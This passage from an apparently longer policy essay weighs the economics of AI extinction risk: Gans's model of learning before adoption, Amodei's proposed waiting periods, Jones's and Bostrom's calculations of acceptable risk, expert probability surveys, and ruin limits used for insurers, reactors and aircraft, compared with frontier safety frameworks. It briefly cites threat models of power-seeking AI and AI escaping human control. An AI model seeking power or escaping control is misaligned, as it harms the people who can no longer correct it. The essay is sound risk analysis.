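Irreversible adoption can still be worth starting on a limited scale. With the same numbers, the best first step is adoption at about 56 percent of full scale if the chance of harm is 9 percent, and about 45 percent if it is 11 percent. A regulator who could not learn would adopt fully in the first case and not at all in the second.

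The table gives Gans's results for the first period, compared with a regulator who cannot learn.

| How regulators learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By watching real use | Faster | Slower if expected benefits exceed expected harm; faster or unchanged if not |
| In the laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Slower if expected benefits exceed expected harm; no change if not |

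The model suits harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Nobody can discover in a laboratory what chatbots will do to students' motivation over several years, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation and job losses as similar cases. A guest article in Business and Finance gives the older example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were extremely useful, but governments eventually banned them after lead had poisoned people and chemicals like Freon had damaged the ozone layer. People discovered the harms by watching real use, but this took decades, and the ozone hole over Antarctica is not expected to close until about the 2060s.

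Gans's paper deals mainly with harms that have precedents, and its reasoning does not apply well to the worst harms. In the model, halving adoption halves the damage, but a single user could be enough to start a pandemic. Gans also assumes that the first warning comes early enough to act on.

Some of the most dangerous AI abilities are among the easier to study before release. Testers can check whether a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen without letting the public use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a beta test that can reveal harm with almost no adoption. Such a test would still miss a danger that arises only when a model has wide access to other systems.

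### Waiting rules proposed in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that earlier safety policy had aimed to "preserve optionality" and that this was no longer enough. In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined legislation in November, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI.

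The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), but Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself. The rule covers internal research, so it does not by itself delay a public release. The wait preserves the option of correcting a flawed model before it helps design its successor and possibly passes the flaw on, since testers would find one faulty model easier to deal with than two.

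The value of a 14-day wait depends on what testers can find in that time, and a fixed wait ends on schedule even if they have found nothing. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the period may grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment.

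Anthropic's other delay comes closer to what the theory recommends. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Meanwhile, it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This resembles the version of the worked example where the developer uses the delay to reduce the danger, though the number of fixed issues doesn't show how much the danger fell.

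Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition weakens the case for waiting alone. If two companies have equivalent systems that may share a hidden flaw, and one waits a year while the other deploys, the world still faces the 5 percent danger. The first company's discoveries help only if it makes them in time and its rival acts on them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would back a pause only if leading developers in several countries joined it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such a pause as an extremely complex form of arms control.

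Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If they did, waiting would also have permanently closed off an option, because no one else could be first.

### When delay is also irreversible

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) used the idea of option value to argue that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. For catastrophes, Sunstein also called for special precautions against the worst case, because people tend to underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters.

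The 2006 article also warned that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm. Delaying a cure does permanent harm to patients who die before it arrives. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Rules can also delay useful technology more than their makers intend. Gans cites a study in which medical implant patents fell by 35 percent after a legal change that threatened to extend manufacturers' liability. Inventors responded to the mere prospect of a rule. A 90-day waiting period could similarly have much longer effects if investors or researchers expect more to follow.

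About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 15 million in any 90 days. Suppose a 90-day wait delays AI's medical benefits by the full 90 days, and that those benefits would have prevented 1 percent of the deaths. About 150,000 people would then die because of the wait. It would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone alive by more than about 1 in 55,000. If developers learned nothing and fixed nothing during the wait, the same number of people would die and no lives would be saved.

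Supporters of speed can fairly object that nobody knows whether a given wait reduces the danger even by that much. But the harm from waiting is just as uncertain, because a new drug must go through clinical trials that may take years, and delaying a model's training by a few weeks may not delay the drug by the same amount. A delay also leaves the survivors able to get the technology later, which extinction would make impossible.

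Developers can reduce the conflict by choosing which part of a release to delay. A hospital laboratory looking for a cure needs a capable model, but it doesn't need the developer to publish the weights or admit anonymous users. Giving vetted researchers early access to a hosted model would bring forward some of the medical benefits, and the developer could still withdraw that access. Early access would not help with dangers that arise inside the developer's company, which the 14-day wait is meant to catch.

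## When expected gains could justify a risk of ruin

A developer can concede that nobody can diversify away, insure or reverse a risk of extinction, and still defend a release by arguing that its expected gains are large enough. Trustees use the same kind of argument when they buy shares, accepting market risk that would remain in any portfolio in return for expected gains. This is the strongest case for taking a risk of ruin because it requires only a way to weigh a better world against the chance of extinction, without relying on gains elsewhere to make up for the loss afterwards.

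### What a gain is worth to the already rich

Expected utility theory averages how good the outcomes would be, weighted by their probabilities, so it needs a number, called a utility, for each outcome. Economists often use this formula for the utility of a year's consumption, c:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log c when γ = 1

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. Someone who consumes ten times as much as a neighbour gets a tenth as much from an extra dollar if γ is 1, and a hundredth as much if γ is 2. For an even chance of permanently doubling their consumption, a person would risk permanently losing up to all of it at γ = 0, half at γ = 1, a third at γ = 2 and about 24 percent at γ = 3.

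When γ is above 1, the same percentage gain adds less utility for a richer person, and utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2, going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 adds as much utility as going from $40,000 to an unlimited income. Enormous riches from AI would therefore add much less utility for people who are already comfortable than the dollar amounts suggest.

### The highest acceptable risk in Jones's model

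In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this theory to AI and extinction. He set the utility of being dead at zero and added a constant, ū, to the utility of each year of life. He chose ū to match American safety policy, which values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, ū is 7, so a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's standard of living and 7 with unlimited wealth. If γ is 3, the two figures are 6 and 6.5.

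A planner decides once whether to adopt AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a chance δ that everyone dies at the start. The planner adds up everybody's future utility, with less weight on later years. In Jones's calibration the total, per person alive today, is

U = ū/(0.01 + m) − 1/[(γ − 1) × (0.01 + m + (γ − 1)g)]

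where m is the yearly death rate and g is the growth rate. The first part is what life would be worth with unlimited consumption, and the second part is the shortfall because consumption is finite. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) × U with AI is greater than U without it, so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (U without AI) / (U with AI)

At γ = 2, U is 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it. AI makes growth five times as fast but raises total welfare by only about 5 percent, so the planner should refuse any extinction risk above 4.9 percent. The table gives Jones's results, which use γ = 1.01 in place of γ = 1.

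| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The choice of γ matters far more than how much AI raises growth. If γ is 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer higher values. The 4.9 percent limit falls to 2.4 percent if consumption would have grown by 4 percent a year without AI.

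Small changes in the risk of extinction can also reverse the decision. In a simpler version, AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction in every year it runs, and the planner chooses when to stop. With γ = 1, the planner runs it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts, for γ of 1, 2 or 3.

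### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling on utility limits the gain from extra consumption but not the gain from extra years of life. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the planner would still accept a risk of 25.8 percent, so almost all of the increase comes from the lower death rate.

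This is the best argument for gambling on AI, but its weakness is that it assumes we can't get the medicine without the danger. Suppose a safer route, such as giving vetted medical researchers access to a hosted model, would halve the death rate without the extinction risk. A planner who already had that medicine would gain only faster growth from a dangerous release, so the limit would fall from 29 percent to 4.3 percent. Supporters of a risky release need to show that the safer route would fail or take much longer.

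Giving more weight to the future can make the planner accept either less or more risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the highest risk worth accepting for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without medical gains but rose from 30 to 91 percent with them. The increase occurs partly because the birth rate stays constant in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently. In another example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, a doubled lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

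Jones also points out that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying. That assumption leaves out what makes extinction undiversifiable. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could mourn them, raise children and rebuild, but extinction would leave no survivors. Jones accepts that many people would treat the two cases differently and that this could lower the limits. How far it would lower them depends on how much the planner values humanity's survival in addition to the lives of people now living.

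### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction a central concern for AI researchers, reached much higher limits by counting only people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will die eventually.

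People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1 percent. If the launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent. The higher figure also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the limit falls from 97 to about 44 percent.

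Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at 97 percent, because waiting can make AI safer. Waiting also has a cost, since about 2.5 percent of today's people would die in each year of it. The formula in Bostrom's appendix implies a rule for when to stop waiting:

launch when the remaining risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of death now (2.5 percent), m₁ is the chance after a successful launch (0.07 percent) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, the rule is to launch once it reaches 18.6 percent. If it halves every year, the rule is to launch at 3.4 percent, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk more. For a risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months from an initial risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. With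 a 3 percent discount rate, the 9.4-year delay becomes 11.3 years, or 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good.

Someone who cared about humanity's survival rather than the lifespans of living people would wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes a planner who waits until another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by less than a year of other dangers would lower it. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, a successful AI would end them, and AI risk shrinks by 10 percent a year. The planner should launch when the risk is just under 1 percent, rather than 18.6 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes about 38 years instead of 9.4. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would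 accept higher risks.

Bostrom acknowledges that the analysis leaves out future generations and does not by itself support any policy. His practical advice is to move quickly towards advanced AI and then be ready to pause briefly, for months or a few years, before full deployment. He thinks researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as by moving the work to less careful countries or becoming permanent.

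The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that the caveat about future generations lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still promoting it. His main complaint is that the analysis replaces people's preferences with their lifespans. Most people, he argues, would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance that everyone dies in 2030. On the forum LessWrong, where *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared, one commenter noted that in the surgery analogy a social planner decides on the operation without considering the patient's wishes. Another wrote that assuming away the future of humanity practically guarantees the answer.

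Bostrom replied that ethics may be easier to study one part at a time, and that governments already spend far more on their living citizens than on people who may exist centuries from now. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist, and the calculation assumes the latter. The surgery analogy obscures this difference because the patient's family and city survive a failed operation.

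### When the expected loss has no limit

Jones and Bostrom treat extinction as a large but finite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that under deep uncertainty the expected loss may have no limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

In a simplified example, γ is 2, so utility is −1/c, and today's consumption is 1. A fall in consumption to a tenth lowers utility by 9, a fall to a hundredth by 99, and a fall to a thousandth by 999. If the chances of these falls are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, each adds about 0.1 to the expected loss. If the series continues, each further step adds about another 0.1, so the expected loss grows without limit. If each step were instead 100 times as rare as the one before, the total would stay near 0.1.

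So the answer depends on how quickly worse outcomes become rarer, and Weitzman argued that with limited evidence they don't become rarer quickly enough. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme falls become rare fast enough for the expected loss to be finite. But scientists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has much heavier tails. The chance of a deeper collapse then shrinks more slowly than the harm grows, so in Weitzman's model people would give up an unlimited amount today for a little extra consumption in the worst futures.

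William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and a society with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of zero consumption, which no society does. In a 2011 article he added that the tails dominate a decision only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tails are very heavy, and society cannot learn and act in time.

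Jones's assumption about death shows how a limit on utility avoids the problem. With ū = 7, a year of life becomes worse than death once consumption falls below a seventh of today's level. If death is the worst that can happen, no outcome can lower utility by more than 6 units a year, and the expected loss in the example is 0.067 instead of infinite. The same limit makes the loss from ruin finite, contrary to Taleb and colleagues' claim that it is infinite.

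Weitzman had anticipated the answer. He accepted that there must be some limit, but for a catastrophe it would have to represent something like the value of civilization, which nobody knows. The expected loss is then finite but depends mostly on a guess about that value. Nordhaus is right that the theorem gives no reason to refuse every risk with a heavy tail. But climate change develops over decades, and people might have much less time to respond to an AI that was escaping human control, so his condition about learning in time is less reassuring for AI.

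### Estimates of the probability

All these arguments depend on a probability, and published estimates range from under 0.01 percent to well above 10 percent. Much of that range exists because the estimates are for different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes disagreement to different assumptions about safeguards, misuse and recovery, and notes that permanent loss of control over the future is a different outcome from extinction.

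For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. For 18 of the 24 risks, the estimate was at least 10 percent. With pragmatic safety measures, it stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

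In that study, however, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a comparable scale to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 percent of the world's yearly output, which the economy could absorb. The 21.5 percent figure therefore includes many losses that humanity's portfolio could offset, so it can't serve as the chance of extinction in Jones's formula. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

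In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) estimated the chance of human extinction from AI this century, then debated and revised their estimates over several months. The AI experts' median was roughly 3 percent, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. The debate did little to narrow the gap.

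A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. When asked specifically about such an outcome resulting from humans losing control of AI, they gave a median of 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone moved the median by as much as the difference between accepting and refusing the gamble in Jones's model at γ = 2.

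Named researchers disagree even more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01 percent, while Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with him, said in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) puts current risk levels well into double-digit percentages. These are personal judgments, and the researchers seldom show how they reached them.

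Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is an exception because its estimate is the product of six probabilities. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that powerful AI agents would be feasible by 2070, 80 percent that people would have strong incentives to build them, and 40 percent that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. The remaining steps were a 65 percent chance that some would seek power in damaging ways, 40 percent that this would permanently disempower humanity, and 95 percent that the result would be a catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent. Critics can dispute one step at a time, but small changes to each probability can change the product substantially. Raising each by a tenth of its value, with the last capped at 100 percent, gives nearly 9 percent. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

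### From 0.1 percent to 10 percent

A planner can spend money to reduce the risk from AI instead of accepting the whole risk or refusing AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

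How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending one year's entire output would remove half of the avoidable part. It is then best to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best share falls to 8.3 percent. Across random combinations of assumptions, the best share averaged above 8 percent, and in most cases at least 1 percent was justified. These results don't count future generations. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective.

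The table applies both of Jones's models to a range of extinction risks. The spending figures use the later paper's baseline, and the deaths are averages for a population of 8.2 billion.

| Chance of extinction | Average deaths | Faster growth alone, γ = 2 | Faster growth alone, γ = 3 | Growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 or 3 | Best yearly spending on prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | Accept | Accept | Accept | None |
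| 1% | 82 million | Accept | Accept | Accept | 16% of output |
| 3% | 246 million | Accept | Refuse | Accept | 27% |
| 5% | 410 million | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 33% |
| 10% | 820 million | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 40% |

If faster growth is the only gain, the highest acceptable risk is between 1.9 and 4.9 percent, depending on γ. That range is in the middle of the published estimates, so a superforecaster would accept the gamble, a typical surveyed researcher would refuse it, and a tournament expert's decision would depend on γ. With medical gains included, the gamble is acceptable at every probability in the table. People who disagree about AI may therefore gain more from asking whether the medical advances require taking the risk than from arguing over whether the risk is 3 or 5 percent.

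At a 1 percent risk, the planner should accept AI and also spend about a sixth of output on making it safer. A developer who cites this result to justify a release but leaves out the safety spending misrepresents it. The limits apply to the total risk from AI, so if a planner uses the entire 4.9 percent on one release, the next must either bring new gains or add no risk. The entry of "none" at 0.1 percent comes from Jones's assumption about how well spending works, and cheaper ways of cutting the risk would still be worthwhile.

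### Whose tolerance for risk?

A trustee fits the level of risk to the beneficiaries, so a widow's trust can hold bonds while a young heir's trust holds shares. Nobody can tailor a risk of extinction to each person, because everyone faces the same chance, however much risk they would have accepted.

People have good reasons to accept different levels of risk. Jones notes that the poor would accept bigger gambles for higher living standards than the rich. With γ = 2, the same formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 10 percent for faster growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 2.4 percent. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy. Any single limit will therefore be too high for some people and too low for others, even if they all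 agree about the facts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and has put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because the risks would soon add up. Aaronson's figure is also a personal limit, which doesn't give a company permission to impose that risk on others.

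Medicine handles this through informed consent. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who accepts the risk, but not on one who refuses. Häggström grants that the idea doesn't transfer easily to technology. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and people already impose tiny risks on strangers whenever they drive. But without a veto, some people will bear the risk against their will. He proposes collective consent, under which companies should get democratic approval for building superintelligence, and suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable requirement.

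A defender of AI can answer that people with incurable diseases never consented to wait either, and that a majority of healthy voters might outvote them. This is a serious objection to treating delay as neutral, but it does not give developers the authority to decide for everyone. A vote would at least count the sick, who currently have no more say than the healthy.

People not yet born can't vote or consent, so someone has to act for them, as a trustee does for beneficiaries who will inherit later. It is hard to say what they would want. They would gain from a world without disease, but they would lose their only chance of existing if the gamble failed. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as a loss to them. If it does, their interests could outweigh those of everyone alive today, because there could be so many of them.

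Governments may not need to settle that question before they act. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* objects that an argument based on all future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which a democratic government could not impose. The paper shows that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

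## Prudence rules that set a limit on ruin

When people weigh gains against a finite chance of ruin, a large enough gain can always justify the risk. Regulators of insurers, nuclear plants and aircraft instead limit the chance of disaster first, and owners then compare the gains of the options within that limit. Such a limit, called a ruin constraint, does not assume that gains elsewhere will make up for the loss.

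### Three ways to write the limit

The British economist A. D. Roy published the earliest version in 1952, a few months after Markowitz's article on portfolio selection. Roy's investor names a disaster level d, such as a return that would leave them unable to pay their debts, and picks the portfolio least likely to fall that far. An investor who knows only the expected return μ and the standard deviation σ can use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution if μ is above d:

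P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

Under Roy's criterion, the investor should make (μ − d)/σ as large as possible. Pav (2015) notes in *Safety Third* that when returns follow a bell curve, this criterion is equivalent to the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of a fund's reward for risk.

Expected gain plays little part in Roy's rule. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) defines the rule as minimizing the probability of disaster while keeping expected wealth at or above the disaster level. If a riskless bond pays more than the disaster level, an investor can eliminate the chance of disaster by buying it, and has no reason under the rule to buy anything else.

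The economist Lester Telser changed this in 1955 by capping the probability instead of minimizing it:

choose the option with the highest expected gain, subject to P(ruin) ≤ α

Suppose the riskless return is 4 percent, a stock portfolio has an expected return of 9 percent and a standard deviation of 16.4 percent, and the investor cannot afford to lose 20 percent in a year. Roy's rule puts all the money in the riskless asset. A rule that caps the chance of such a loss at 1 percent allows up to 72 percent in stocks, if returns follow a bell curve.

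Assuming a bell curve is dangerous here because it can greatly understate the chance of a large loss. In the earlier example of a common-factor loss, a very large portfolio had a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a standard deviation of about 10 percent. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation puts the chance of losing half or more at less than 1 in 2 million. Chebyshev's inequality gives a crude but valid upper limit of 4.1 percent.

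A cap counts how often losses cross a line but not how far they go. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, counts both:

ES = [1/(1 − α)] × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from α to 1

VaR(u), or value at risk, is the loss that the holder has a probability of 1 − u of exceeding, and α is the confidence level, such as 99.5 percent. Suppose one loan has a 0.4 percent chance of losing $100 million and another has a 0.4 percent chance of losing $10 billion. At 99.5 percent, each loan has a value at risk of zero, because it loses money less than 0.5 percent of the time. Their expected shortfalls are $80 million and $8 billion.

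A lender could also get around a cap by splitting a risk. Two independent loans of the first kind each pass a 0.5 percent cap on the chance of any loss, but together they have a 0.8 percent chance of a loss, which exceeds the cap. A developer that applied a cap to each AI release separately could likewise exceed it over a series of releases.

Expected shortfall suits large losses that people can recover from. It works badly for extinction because it requires a figure for the loss, and Weitzman argued that nobody knows that figure. A cap on the probability of ruin avoids this problem because it requires only a definition of ruin.

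### Limits for insurers, reactors and aircraft

European Union law requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its losses over the next year with 99.5 percent probability. An insurer that falls short must submit a recovery plan and normally has six months to restore its capital. Switzerland uses expected shortfall at 99 percent instead. The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent for trading losses.

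The European standard accepts a 1 in 200 chance of failure each year. If 1,000 insurers held exactly the required capital, about five a year would run out of it. Supervisors can accept this because other insurers can take over the policies. Nobody could do that after a worldwide catastrophe, so a 1 in 200 annual chance would be far too high a limit for the risk of extinction.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy holds that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant face from all other causes. That added risk is hard to measure, so the commission uses two simpler goals. The chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. The goals guide decisions but are not conditions in every licence.

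Aircraft certification sets the strictest numerical limit. In Europe and the United States, a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They then divided that rate by 100, assuming that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever its estimated probability.

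### An example where the rules disagree

Suppose a society must choose between three ways of handling a new AI model. Gains are changes in the value of everything the society has, and ruin means losing all of it.

| Option | Gain if nothing goes wrong | Chance of ruin | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 30% | 1% | 28.7% | 12.9% |
| Restricted release | 12% | 0.05% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
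| No release | 2% | 0.01% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Under a typical portfolio rule, each option's score is its expected gain minus (γ/2) × σ², where γ measures dislike of risk. With γ = 3, the broad release scores 26.2 percent, the restricted release 11.8 percent and no release 2 percent. The broad release has a lower standard deviation than the stock portfolio above. The planner would switch to the restricted release only if γ were above 20, far above the values economists usually use.

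Limiting the chance of ruin to 0.1 percent rules out the broad release, so the planner picks the restricted release, which has the larger gain of the two remaining options. Under Roy's rule, the planner chooses not to release at all, since that option has the smallest chance of ruin.

The constraint implicitly puts a value on the loss from ruin. Leaving that loss out, the broad release gains 29.7 percent on average and the restricted release 12 percent. A planner who chooses the restricted release gives up 17.7 percentage points of average gain to lower the risk of ruin by 0.95 points, which is worthwhile only if ruin is more than about 19 times as bad as losing the society's present wealth. That valuation looks reasonable if ruin means extinction, because the loss includes everyone's life and all later years. It may be too high if ruin means a collapse that survivors could repair in a generation.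 Ruin therefore needs a strict definition, or the constraint will block ventures that ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles better.

### Which AI rules state a probability?

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. No company stated a limit on acceptable risk in terms of both probability and severity, and none described a process for choosing one.

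Some companies defined the harm in numbers. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, saying its thresholds there were exploratory.

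Several companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it does not specify what probability of harm is acceptable. As a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

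Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, contains more numbers than earlier versions but sets no cap on the probability of catastrophic harm. One threshold covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of Covid-19 or worse, and another covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. At each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so it weighs the two together without first ruling out options that exceed a risk limit.

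The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI resembles a ruin constraint but sets no numerical limit on the probability of ruin. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, explain why those tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. They may proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise they must reduce the risk, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company decides how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to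 relax the standard just before a release.

| Rule | Outcome to avoid | Limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU insurance law | Losses greater than the insurer's capital | 1 in 200 a year |
| US nuclear safety goals | Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Aircraft certification | A given catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks above the company's own criteria | None stated |
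| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | None stated |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or destabilization of global systems | None stated |

Developers can fairly reply that engineers have failure records for valves and engines, while nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. A precise number could give false confidence. But a company that states no limit still has one, and outsiders can only infer it from the releases the company approves. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would let others dispute it and see if it is later weakened.

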